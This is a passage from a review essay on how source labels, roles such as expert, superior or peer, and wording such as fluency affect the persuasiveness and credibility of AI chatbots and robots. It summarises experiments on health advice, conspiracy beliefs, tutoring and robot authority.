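A much larger experiment tested whether a medical title makes an AI more credible. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, had 1,502 US adults read exchanges in which a fictional patient asks for advice, such as whether chest discomfort calls for an emergency room visit. The advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not built for clinical use. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source.

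On a five-point scale, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The human nurse's lead over both AI sources was significant, but the difference between the two AI sources was not. This null result is more informative than Teigen and colleagues' because there were about 500 people per label. Based on the published standard errors, the data are compatible with the AI nurse scoring anywhere from about 0.2 points below ChatGPT to less than 0.1 above it. The title "nurse" therefore did not give the AI anything close to the human nurse's lead.

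But the comparison was between a famous product and an unknown one. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from being familiar, and that people may already assume a general chatbot knows medicine. Either effect could have hidden a benefit from the title. A cleaner test would describe the same unfamiliar system with and without medical training, as Teigen and colleagues did.

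The title's effect also varied with how sceptical participants were of medicine. Sceptical participants agreed, for instance, that they understood their health better than most doctors do. The more sceptical participants were, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Scepticism did not reliably correlate with how competent they thought the human nurse or ChatGPT was. A medical title may therefore attract some people and put off others, even when its average effect is close to zero.

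The human expert had a similar advantage in Germany, where 1,059 people read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half believed that a chatbot had answered the questions, and half believed that a scientist had. On seven-point scales, they rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They rated the information at 5.38 when they believed it came from the scientist and 4.96 when they believed it came from the chatbot. They also thought the scientist was more objective. The researchers had predicted higher ratings for the chatbot, on the theory that people regard machines as more objective than humans.

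### Measuring changes of mind

These experiments asked people to judge advice, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether a message changed people's views. In their study, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message written by GPT-4o. One group was told that the author was an expert AI model trained in US policy, another that it was a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author.

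Support rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average, and by nearly the same amount under every label. The expert AI label did 1.04 points worse than the human expert label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points worse to 0.80 better. It did 0.11 points better than no label, with an interval from 1.73 worse to 1.96 better. People had noticed the labels: 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group believed what they had read about the author. (In the published article, 57 people in the human group failed this check. The preprint gave the figure as 74.)

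Because one group saw no label, the experiment also suggests how much an expert label adds to an anonymous message's effect. Calling an AI an expert seems to add at most about 2 points. But Gallegos and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to persuade with evidence and expert endorsements, so even people who saw no label read a message that appealed to experts. An expert label may add more to a message without such endorsements.

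Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested labels in live conversation. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI or an "expert", and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. Participants' confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

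Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favoured a model without label and style over one that included them by about 518,000 to 1. The larger model had six extra terms, covering the label, the style and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over the six, the evidence is about 9 to 1 against each, which is solid but not overwhelming.

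The experiment implied, but did not state, that the "expert" was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people told they were talking with an expert wrote as if it were a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. More people quit the expert version than the AI version (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit had kept their original view.

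*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found a clear label effect. Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some knew they were talking with an AI. Others believed their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points in the AI group and 12.9 points in the human group, even though none of the supposed humans had medical expertise.

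Part of this gap may come from who was excluded. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, nearly a third of the human group, and had no corresponding reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. If those 87 people were counted and had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human group would have been just under 9 points, less than 2 points more than in the AI group. The human version also came with a backstory and artificial delays, so the label was not the only difference.

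People rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. This suggests that the human label worked by making the partner seem more honest rather than more knowledgeable. But people gave these ratings after the debate, and someone who has just been persuaded may well rate their partner as more neutral.

The closest test of an expert against a peer is *Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 preprint by Natasha Goel, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. People in the treatment groups each had up to five rounds of conversation with the same model, GPT-4o. Depending on their group, they believed they were talking with ChatGPT, an expert on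 the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

All three versions made people less certain, and 29% of people switched to the accurate belief. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, an article about the study, Goel (2025) concludes that the content may matter more than the supposed speaker, since ChatGPT persuaded people without special credibility as a source. This conclusion is compatible with an advantage for experts, because the label was the only planned difference between the groups and it still affected certainty.

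The fellow respondent was someone "who disagreed with them", so people may have seen an opponent rather than the equal this comparison calls for. Some of the expert's advantage could then be due to that disagreement rather than to expertise. That advantage also does not show that the expert label was more persuasive than the ChatGPT label, because ChatGPT's effect could have fallen between the other two without differing reliably from either.

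### Kind of source and rank of source

The kind of source (human or AI) and its rank (expert or not) are separate questions, and nearly all of these comparisons address only one. Experiments like those of Gallegos and Boissin are therefore not enough to show that labels do not matter. The table sorts the comparisons by what differs between the labels.

| What differs | Labels compared | Experiment | Result |
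|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, both experts | Human expert, expert AI | Gallegos and colleagues | Human 1 point ahead, not significant |
| Kind, both experts | Human expert, specially trained AI | Teigen and colleagues | Human 11 to 19 points ahead |
| Kind, both experts | Nurse, AI nurse | Landrum and colleagues | Human 0.4 points ahead, out of 5 |
| Kind, neither an expert | Student, journalist or trainee; AI | Ballot and colleagues | Human 6 points ahead |
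| Rank, both human | Expert, fellow respondent | *Artificial Influence?* | Expert ahead |
| Rank, both human | Professional, average citizen | Teigen and colleagues | Expert 6 to 7 points ahead, not significant |
| Rank, both AI | Specially trained AI, AI | Teigen and colleagues | Expert 1 to 7 points ahead, not significant |
| Rank, both AI | AI nurse, ChatGPT | Landrum and colleagues | No significant difference |
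| Kind and rank | "Expert", AI | Boissin and colleagues | No significant difference |

The two best-known null results provide little evidence about whether authority affects persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues called both of their named sources experts. Boissin and colleagues called only one source an expert, but many people may already regard an AI that has read most of the internet as one. If so, both studies compared two authorities, and we would expect them to be similarly persuasive even if authority matters a great deal.

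Of the studies that compared sources of different rank, only *Artificial Influence?* was both large and about people's own beliefs. It found an effect, but its sources were presented as human. Only two experiments compared rank among sources presented as AIs. One was too small to detect a difference of a few points, and the other compared an unknown specialist AI with the world's best-known chatbot. Both used ratings, and neither let participants talk with the AI.

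Differences in expertise also don't explain why Ballot and Boissin disagree. If expertise were the main factor, Boissin's expert should have had a larger advantage over the AI than Ballot's students and trainees did, but the expert had none. Ballot and colleagues suggest instead that people may be warier of AI when the subject is health, and that the public may have become more suspicious of language models between the two studies. The participants they excluded could also explain the difference. These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differed in subject, date and exclusions.

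### Why labels matter in some experiments and not others

Boissin and colleagues favour the explanation that the source matters little when the arguments are good, because the facts persuade people, who would accept them from anyone. Hahn and colleagues' energy-drink experiment fits this explanation, since the source made a reliable difference only when the argument was weak. Work by Ji and Zhang, summarised in the 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, also fits. They found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and that strong arguments partly offset this effect.

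The explanation predicts that labels matter most when arguments are weak, but Teigen and colleagues' data give it little support. They presented each argument either as statistics or as one person's story, and people generally found the statistics more persuasive. On health and finance, the effect of the label did not reliably depend on which version people read. On politics it did, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. The specially trained AI scored 74.3 with statistics and 46.9 with a story, while the type of argument made no reliable difference for the other labels. Perhaps people expect a trained AI to be good with numbers but don't value its anecdotes. Each combination had only about 25 people, so this result could also be due to chance.

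A stronger objection comes from an experiment on trust in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control has benefits that most economists deny. Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version also included a picture of the head of OpenAI with a politician from that party.

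Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The model had the same instructions in both cases, so its arguments were not designed to be weaker after the warning. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so the warning seems to have made them resist the arguments rather than stop listening.

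Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, which supports the view that persuasion comes mainly from the arguments. The other quarter or so depended on what people believed about the source. The warning was about the model's honesty rather than its expertise, and it was far more forceful than a job title. The result therefore shows that a source can matter alongside good arguments, but not how much an expert title would add.

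Another possible explanation is that conversation weakens labels, but it fits the experiments poorly. A user sees the label once, then reads many replies that each give new evidence of what the speaker knows. Since good arguments make a speaker seem expert, the label might matter a lot in the first minute and little by the fifth. Yet three of the four experiments with live conversations found some sign that the supposed source mattered, the exception being Boissin and colleagues'. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment used single messages, where a label should have had the most influence, and found no effect.

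Pooled data do not settle the question either. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions. AI had more effect than humans on behaviour in one-way communication, such as a newscast, but not in live chat. These results again compare AI with humans, not levels of authority. An average showing no difference could also hide opposite results in individual experiments, depending on which human and which AI the researchers chose.

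The choice of outcome explains more of the difference between studies. Experiments that ask people to rate a message tend to find a preference for human sources, as Landrum and colleagues and the German researchers did. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise found that AI labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured both ratings and persuasion in the same people. The strongest warning lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the model had been by 0.31 standard deviations, and the model's actual effect on their beliefs by 0.22. Ratings can therefore exaggerate how much a label matters, though in this case not by much.

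This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked people how accurate the message was and found no difference between labels. It may also have mattered that people in Teigen's experiment, Landrum's and the German one were considering advice meant for someone else: Robert, a fictional patient or an imagined friend. People give up nothing by preferring a doctor on another person's behalf. Someone who has just read a convincing answer to their own question, with no doctor available, may care less about its source.

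For the company with the sleeping tablet chatbot, the label most likely to increase persuasion is "human", which would be dishonest. In some of these experiments, supposed human experts and even supposed human amateurs persuaded people more than an acknowledged AI did. The evidence that calling the chatbot an "AI pharmacist" would help is much weaker. Estimates of the effect range from zero to about 7 points on ratings of how someone else would likely react. None of these experiments introduced the same acknowledged AI as an expert to some users and as a peer to others, let them talk with it, and measured whether their own views changed.

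## Testing the role: teacher, superior or peer

Unlike a label, which users read once, a role shapes how the agent behaves. An agent playing a tutor explains and corrects mistakes, while one playing a fellow student puzzles over the problem aloud. Some roles also give the agent power, such as running the session or deciding what the user earns. Experiments on roles fill part of the gap left by the label experiments, because participants knew they were dealing with a machine, and several researchers recorded what people did after hearing from it. But changing the role usually changes the agent's voice, manner and wording together, and sometimes its advice, so it is harder to tell which change had the effect.

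### Three tutors on a screen

Baylor and Kim, in *Simulating Instructional Roles through Pedagogical Agents*, built three animated tutors for a web program that taught university students to plan lessons. The Expert was a professor in his forties who spoke in an authoritative monotone, pointed at things, showed no emotion and gave information. The Motivator was a casually dressed student in his twenties who gestured expressively, offered encouragement and sometimes admitted he found the work hard. The Mentor looked older than the Motivator and less formal than the Expert, spoke calmly, and gave both information and encouragement. All three were male, with the same mouth movements and scripts of the same length.

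The scripts differed in substance as well as tone. The Expert listed suitable formats for testing a pupil, such as multiple-choice questions, essays and portfolios. The Motivator remarked that the task didn't look easy, gave an example about testing computer skills and said he was sure the student could work it out.

In the first experiment, 78 students listened to one of the tutors for about ten minutes and rated him. In the second, 71 trainee teachers worked with one of the tutors for about 90 minutes and could ask for advice. They then planned a lesson on multiplying fractions, which a researcher graded without knowing which tutor each had worked with. The table gives the results of the second experiment on five-point scales.

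| Measure | Expert | Motivator | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's credibility | 3.99 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| How engaging the tutor was | 2.63 | 3.50 | 3.66 |
| Trainees' confidence, before and after | 3.03, 3.06 | 2.67, 2.96 | 2.50, 3.05 |
| Quality of the lesson plan | 2.85 | 2.54 | 3.15 |

Like the students in the first experiment, trainees found the Expert the most credible and the least engaging, but they wrote the best plans after working with the Mentor. Baylor and Kim report that the Mentor's trainees did significantly better than the others, and that trainees with either knowledgeable tutor did significantly better than those with the Motivator. The evidence for both differences is borderline. Recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the differences are about 1.6 and 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The Expert's trainees averaged 2.85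 and those of the Motivator, the peer, averaged 2.54, a difference of less than one standard error.

The trainees' confidence is no stronger as evidence for the peer role. It rose more with the Motivator and the Mentor than with the Expert, and Baylor and Kim suggest that a struggling peer makes students think "if he can do it, so can I". But the difference was not quite statistically significant, and all three groups finished at about the same level. The groups that gained most had started lowest, which could easily happen by chance.

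These experiments measured learning rather than persuasion, and the Motivator offered less to learn. Each role also had its own script and voice, so the experiments can't show how much either contributed, although students in the first experiment named the voice as a key factor in their ratings. Still, the Mentor's results suggest that testers should not treat "expert" and "peer" as the only choices, since an agent can be both knowledgeable and companionable.

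### A robot in charge

A professor on a screen has no power over the student, but in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) gave a robot real authority over all their participants and formal authority over half of them. They then measured how far it could change people's answers. The robot was Pepper, the humanoid also used in the charity pilot by Vonschallen and colleagues. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 41, did difficult tests of attention and memory. In one, they listened to a list of directions and worked out where on a grid the directions led. Each person gave a first answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

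Half the participants met Pepper as a peer. Saunderson ran the session, introduced the robot as a helper and asked for its opinion after hearing the participant's first guess. For the other half, Pepper was the experimenter. Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes the robot alone in the room, welcoming people to its study and asking for their final answers itself.

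Pepper also controlled money in both roles. University of Toronto Engineering explains that everyone did a set of three tasks twice. The first time, Pepper offered financial rewards for correct answers, and the second time it imposed penalties for wrong ones.

The peer robot persuaded people more than the authority robot did, and rewards worked better than penalties. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* gives approximate figures for the two roles.

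| Pepper's role | Persuasiveness with men | Persuasiveness with women |
|---|---|---|
| Peer | 60% | 60% |
| Authority | 25% | 45% |

If the study had equal numbers of men and women, the peer robot led by about 25 percentage points overall. Popular Science describes the figures both as the strength of the robot's influence and as the share of people it persuaded. The first description fits better, because the researchers measured how much Pepper influenced people's second answers. The article also reports that by the end, most people in the authority group had changed answers on the robot's advice.

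With 16 people per role, a test can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the true gap may well be smaller than the reported one. The contrast between men and women with the authority robot comes from only 16 people. In a separate study of robots' persuasive strategies, Saunderson and Nejat found no significant difference in influence between men and women. A designer would need to see the result repeated before relying on it.

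Saunderson and Nejat use prospect theory to explain the advantage of rewards. The theory holds that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. If people saw the robot's suggestion as safer than their own guess, they would accept it more readily when a reward was at stake. But the rewards came first, so tiredness or growing doubt about Pepper's advice could also explain why the robot had less influence later.

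The two roles differed in more than rank. A human researcher vouched for the peer robot and was present to see whether people ignored it. People who met the authority robot looked around for the missing human, and most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. They may also have wondered why an experimenter would give hints, since someone who runs a test might want to see who gives in. A helper's suggestion looks more like an honest guess, so it would be reasonable to give it more weight.

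Pepper's role as experimenter also did not imply that it was better at counting or remembering. The result therefore concerns a superior and a peer, and a robot presented as an expert on the task might have been more persuasive than either.

### Legitimacy, dominance and reactance

Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority. Saunderson told Popular Science that people accept someone's authority when they share an identity and goals with that person and trust them to achieve those goals. For example, students have reason to follow a teacher if they believe the teacher is willing and able to teach. Most participants were probably meeting a social robot for the first time, so they had no history of shared identity, goals or trust with it.

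People may also have seen the robot as domineering, particularly when it reminded them of the money they would lose, or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Psychologists call resistance to such a threat reactance, and it can make people reject advice they would have accepted from someone who left them more choice. Saunderson thought reactance might explain the difference between men and women, since a review of 70 studies had found men more defiant towards authority, but called this explanation "a bit speculative".

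A tester can separate these explanations because each implies a different remedy. If the robot lacks legitimacy, an introduction from a trusted person or institution should help. If it is too domineering, a gentler manner should help even if it keeps its rank. If reactance is the cause, telling people that the decision is theirs should make the robot more persuasive. Without that assurance, they are likely to resist its good advice as well as its bad.

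Research on obedience gives some support to the idea that legitimacy matters, though it measures compliance and can't show whether anyone was persuaded. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found that people obeyed a robot experimenter less than a human one. But robots can still get people to do tedious or questionable things. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues) describes a robot experimenter that kept people labelling data after they had complained, and an android copy of a famous professor that got people to shred documents. Both robots got their authority from humans. The android's influence depended on people knowing what the professor had achieved, and a researcher had introduced the other robot as the experimenter, whereas nobody introduced Saunderson and Nejat's authority robot.

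Other robots have behaved forcefully. In one study resembling an evacuation, a robot redirected people to a different exit by following them closely, speaking in a low, dominating voice and opening its arms to block their path. Anyone who complied may have turned round only because the robot was in the way.

### Authority from behaviour alone

Chang and colleagues asked whether a robot could seem authoritative without relying on anyone else's status. They interviewed 11 researchers who secretly control robots during experiments. To keep participants from suspecting a human operator, these researchers limit what the robot can say and keep its timing and movement regular. Chang and colleagues instead designed a robot that chatted freely, paused for anything from half a second to five seconds, moved unevenly, and commented on things behind it. They expected people to think the robot was unusually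 intelligent or controlled by a human, and therefore to see it as more authoritative.

Researchers showed people in Taiwan videos of a new robot or a conventional one guiding a visitor round a museum, and analysed the responses of 942 of them. Participants imagined being the visitor and decided whether to agree to four requests: to fill in a questionnaire, walk the robot to its charger, donate 1,000 yen and listen to an advertisement. They agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the new robot and 3.42 from the conventional one, but rated the new robot's authority lower, at 3.87 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale.

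Both differences are small, at about 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, and the difference in compliance was only just significant (p = 0.047). More than half of the compliance difference came from the request to hear an advertisement, which 99% of participants accepted from the new robot and 92% from the conventional one. (The published counts for the four requests imply averages about 0.1 higher than the reported ones in both groups.) Agreeing only meant watching another 30-second video, and some participants were curious to see what would happen.

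Chang and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the behaviours did convey a kind of authority, but the questionnaire missed it. Participants rated how much they felt "the presence of an authority in the room", and may have thought of the museum. The researchers also consider that the new robot was simply better company, which seems more likely. Participants called the conventional robot cold and rigid, and said that the new one understood the visitor. They rated the two as equally capable, so perceived competence does not explain the difference.

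Within the experiment, people who felt the agent had more authority did agree to more requests, about 0.1 more for each point on the scale. But the researchers had not randomly assigned this feeling, so, as with trust in the charity chatbots, it may not have caused the agreement.

### Expertise, goodwill and similarity

If being good company raises compliance, a friendly robot might do better than an expert one. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues tested this in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, using the robot Pepper as an exercise instructor. Pepper asked people to repeat a wrist-turning exercise for tennis elbow for as long as they liked, up to 30 turns. Everyone received the same instructions and encouragement, and only the conversation beforehand differed.

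The expert robot said that physiotherapists had programmed it and gave facts about tennis elbow. Another version showed goodwill by asking how people felt about the session and responding sympathetically. A third asked about people's exercise preferences and claimed to share them, whatever the answer. The control version talked about its own size, local transport and the weather.

| Conversation before the exercise | People | Average number of wrist turns |
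|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity | 20 | 25.3 |

People did significantly more turns for the goodwill and similarity versions than for the control. The expert version did not differ significantly from any of the others. People did 4.4 more turns for it than for the control, and the published standard deviations are compatible with a difference of anywhere from 1 turn fewer to about 10 more. The results therefore do not show that expertise is ineffective or that similarity works better. Winkle and colleagues also point out that only the expert version discussed the condition the exercise treats, which could have affected people apart from any impression of expertise.

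The expert version's claims of expertise may have added little, because participants across all conditions had rated Pepper's expertise at 4.02 out of 5 before the exercise began. After the exercise, ratings of expertise, goodwill and likeability did not differ reliably between versions, even though behaviour did. Some participants said they found it hard to judge whether a machine was honest or cared about them, so ratings designed for people may work badly for robots.

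The task also suited a warm approach. Turning a wrist takes no expertise, and the participants had no injury to treat, so they lacked only a reason to carry on. An expert's knowledge matters more when the listener has to decide what is true.

A choice between unfamiliar products is closer to that situation. In *Social Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Hashemian, Paiva and colleagues had two robots promote different coffee capsules to 51 people. One described the quality of its coffee, while the other told jokes. People saw the robots as differing in competence and warmth, but the two were about equally persuasive. With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. It still suggests, as Winkle and colleagues found, that an agent can persuade about as well without claiming expertise when the stakes are low.

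### A health department and a friend

In these experiments, every change of mind counts as a success for the agent, whether or not its advice was good. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) made half of their chatbots' advice wrong. Their participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who support mothers and newborns in their own villages. None had used a chatbot based on a language model before.

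The researchers showed participants pictures of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same recommendation in different ways. Asked when a baby should have the BCG vaccine, the neutral chatbot answered only "at birth". Another reported that 84% of health workers in the area give it at birth. The friend version attributed the advice to Radhika, a local health worker, and the official version attributed it to Health Department guidelines.

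Each worker judged two of the chatbots on routine questions and the other two on contested ones. The official training had clear answers to the routine questions, but its answers to the contested ones conflicted with local realities, such as a family resisting a hospital birth. The table shows how often workers said they would follow the advice.

| Chatbot's voice | Clear case, right advice | Clear case, wrong advice | Contested case, right advice | Contested case, wrong advice |
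|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| What most colleagues do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Friend | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health Department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

Workers accepted 34 of the friend's 36 wrong answers but only 2 of the Health Department's 25, and the pattern held in both clear and contested cases. These numbers are small, but so large a gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Workers nevertheless liked the friend best. It won 53 of its 61 side-by-side comparisons with another chatbot, and the Health Department won 11.

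Workers followed 91% of the friend's answers and 58% of the Health Department's, counting right and wrong advice together. A researcher who measured only compliance would have recommended the friend. The workers accepted the Health Department's right advice at least as often as the neutral chatbot's, so reactance does not explain the difference. They were selecting among the Health Department's answers, which people who resent authority would have less reason to do.

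In interviews, workers said the official style made them stop and check the advice against what they knew. One recalled, "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake." Another described agreeing with the friend as "just a quick yes". In contested cases, some took a colleague's example as evidence in itself, reasoning that she would know what happens in villages like theirs.

The voices also changed what the chatbots claimed. In the case of the family that resists a hospital birth, the official version wrongly said that the guidelines tell workers not to insist, which a trained worker can recognise as false. The friend version said that a colleague had stopped trying to persuade a family. The worker cannot check this story, and it could well be true even though the advice is bad. The result may therefore be due as much to the difference between a rule and an anecdote as to the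 difference between an authority and a friend.

Wadhwa and colleagues do not think it foolish for workers to trust colleagues, since experienced ones often know what families will accept and which referrals will succeed. The chatbot benefits from that trust but is not accountable to anyone in the village. But the workers saw single answers in still pictures and only said what they would do. They could also check the advice against an average of 15 years' experience. A patient lacks that experience, so an official voice might make her accept a wrong answer.

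### Tools and companions

A friendly presentation can also lower people's reported trust. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the tool video rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.77, while those who saw the companion video rated it at 4.31. The companion video made people more inclined to think that the models had thoughts and intentions, but did not increase their trust in the outputs.

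Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected how much people relied on a model. A new group of 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 74.4% of the time after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The difference was not significant, so the lower stated trust in companions was not matched by lower reliance.

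The machine video had a more useful effect. When Theta contradicted itself, participants' average agreement with its answers fell from 85% to 62%, but people who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers. Knowing how the models work may have helped them notice the contradictions.

Differences in how the studies presented the role may explain why these results seem to conflict with the health workers' trust in the friend. Chen and colleagues' videos described language models in general, and Theta's answers were the same whichever video people had seen. The Indian chatbot brought the friend into every answer and gave the friend's experience as a reason to accept it. A role that supplies reasons in this way would probably influence people more than a general description.

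### When a peer does better than a superior

A peer has the advantage when users already know enough and need encouragement, as in the wrist exercise, or when the superior has rank but is no better informed. A peer may also have relevant experience that an official lacks. These advantages don't extend to technical questions that the user cannot answer, where Baylor and Kim's results, though weak, favour the knowledgeable tutors.

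The woman asking about her sleeping tablets needs to know whether two drugs interact, and an agent acting as a pharmacist offers her knowledge without having any power over her. The results with Pepper as experimenter are therefore a poor guide to how she would respond. The health-worker study is more relevant, and it suggests that the "fellow patient" version could be risky. A chatbot has never been a patient, so if it tells her that someone like her took both drugs and was fine, the story would be invented, and she may find it persuasive and be unable to check it.

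To find out whether an agent's apparent rank or apparent knowledge makes it more persuasive, a tester could vary the two separately. The agent would either run the session or assist the user, and the tester would introduce it as either trained or untrained in the subject. All four versions should give the same advice, and a human should be present in all of them or in none. Some of the advice should be wrong, so that the tester can tell whether users who resist the agent are rejecting its authority or catching its mistakes.

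## Testing the language: fluency, confidence, formality and warmth

An agent can sound knowledgeable without a title or an official role. If the woman asks about her tablets and the chatbot replies "Yes, those are safe together", it seems to know more than if it replies "I think they're probably fine". Researchers test how much such wording matters by keeping the label, the role and the advice the same and changing only how the agent talks. This is difficult because rewording an answer often changes what it claims.

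### Four ways to describe a cathedral

*Rhetorical Robots*, by Andrist, Spannan and Mutlu, varied how much a robot knew separately from how well it spoke. In the study, 48 people planned a tour of a fictional city with help from two small Lego robots, Sam and Ky. At each of ten stops, the robots described two similar landmarks, such as two art museums, and the person chose one to visit. A knowledgeable robot gave four facts about its landmark, and a less knowledgeable one gave two. A skilled speaker used three of the five cues below in each description, and an unskilled one used none.

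| Cue | Skilled speaker | Unskilled speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | Recommends a café for lunch "to get out of the hot sun" | Recommends the café for lunch |
| Prior experience | Mentions having sent many people to a museum | Mentions only that the museum is popular |
| Organisation | Gives a castle's age, then adds that it is the city's oldest landmark | Puts a remark about architecture between the two |
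| Metaphor | Compares a sunny beach to a towel fresh from the dryer | Calls the beach "quite hot" |
| Fluency | Pauses for 0.3 seconds between sentences | Pauses for 1.2 seconds |

Crossing knowledge with skill produces four kinds of speaker. The next table shows how each one described the invented Elberam Cathedral.

| Speaker | Facts | Description |
|---|---|---|
| True expert | 4 | Visible from all over the city, towers "as tall as the clouds on some days", spiral stairways, over 350 steps |
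| Perceived expert | 2 | Visible from all over the city, towers "as tall as the clouds on some days" |
| Perceived novice | 4 | Visible from all over the city (long pause), high towers (long pause), spiral stairways, over 350 steps |
| True novice | 2 | Visible from all over the city (long pause), high towers |

Of the landmarks people chose, 66% were described with four facts and the rest with two. Skilled speakers described 57% of the chosen landmarks, and unskilled speakers described the rest. These figures understate both effects because they include pairs of robots that were equally knowledgeable or equally skilled, where the choices had to split evenly. When the robots differed, the shares work out to about 74% for the more knowledgeable robot and 60% for the more skilled one.

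Skill helped whether the robot gave two facts or four, with no sign that it helped more in either case. If the effects of skill and knowledge add up, a halting robot with four facts would beat an eloquent one with two in nearly two-thirds of choices. Yet people rated these two robots about equally persuasive, and Andrist and colleagues conclude that skill can make up for missing knowledge in how persuasive a robot seems. With only about 24 ratings of each, the study could easily have missed a difference. Even so, a tester who relied on ratings would probably overestimate how much eloquence affects people's choices.

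Skilled speakers also seemed more competent and more sociable, but not reliably more trustworthy. Giving more facts did raise trustworthiness ratings. This is some evidence that polished speech affects how expert a speaker seems more than how honest they seem.

The experiment can't show which cues produced the effect, because each skilled description combined three of them. Some cues also added claims. A robot that says it sends many visitors to a museum is offering its experience as a reason to go, but Sam and Ky had no such experience. Part of the effect may therefore have come from false evidence rather than style. Andrist and colleagues warn against using the cues everywhere. In their example, which is close to the sleeping tablet case, a robot could do harm by sounding expert about a prescription drug without knowing much about the drug or the patient.

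*Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Ziadee, Boukaram and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up with 96 people, compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking robots in the United States. Rhetorical cues mattered more in Arabic. Either language or country could explain the difference, since both changed together. Even so, wording that a company has tested in English may not work the same way in translation.

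### When every answer is fluent

Fluency and organisation distinguished the robots because half of the scripts lacked them. A current language model writes smooth, orderly prose whether its answer is right or wrong, so smoothness is a poor guide to accuracy. It may still make users more likely to believe the answer. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) presented identical text as a Wikipedia article, as ChatGPT output or as speech from the voice assistant Alexa. According to The Signpost's *Participants rated the same text presented in Wikipedia lower than in ChatGPT* (2024), people found the text least credible as a Wikipedia article, although they rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy of the three sources in general. One possible reason is that errors are easier to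 spot on a still page than in speech or in text that appears as one reads.

A model can also easily change the length of its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people language models' answers to exam and trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the chance that each was right. The answers came in three lengths: a single sentence of about nine words with no reasons, a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, and a long one of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

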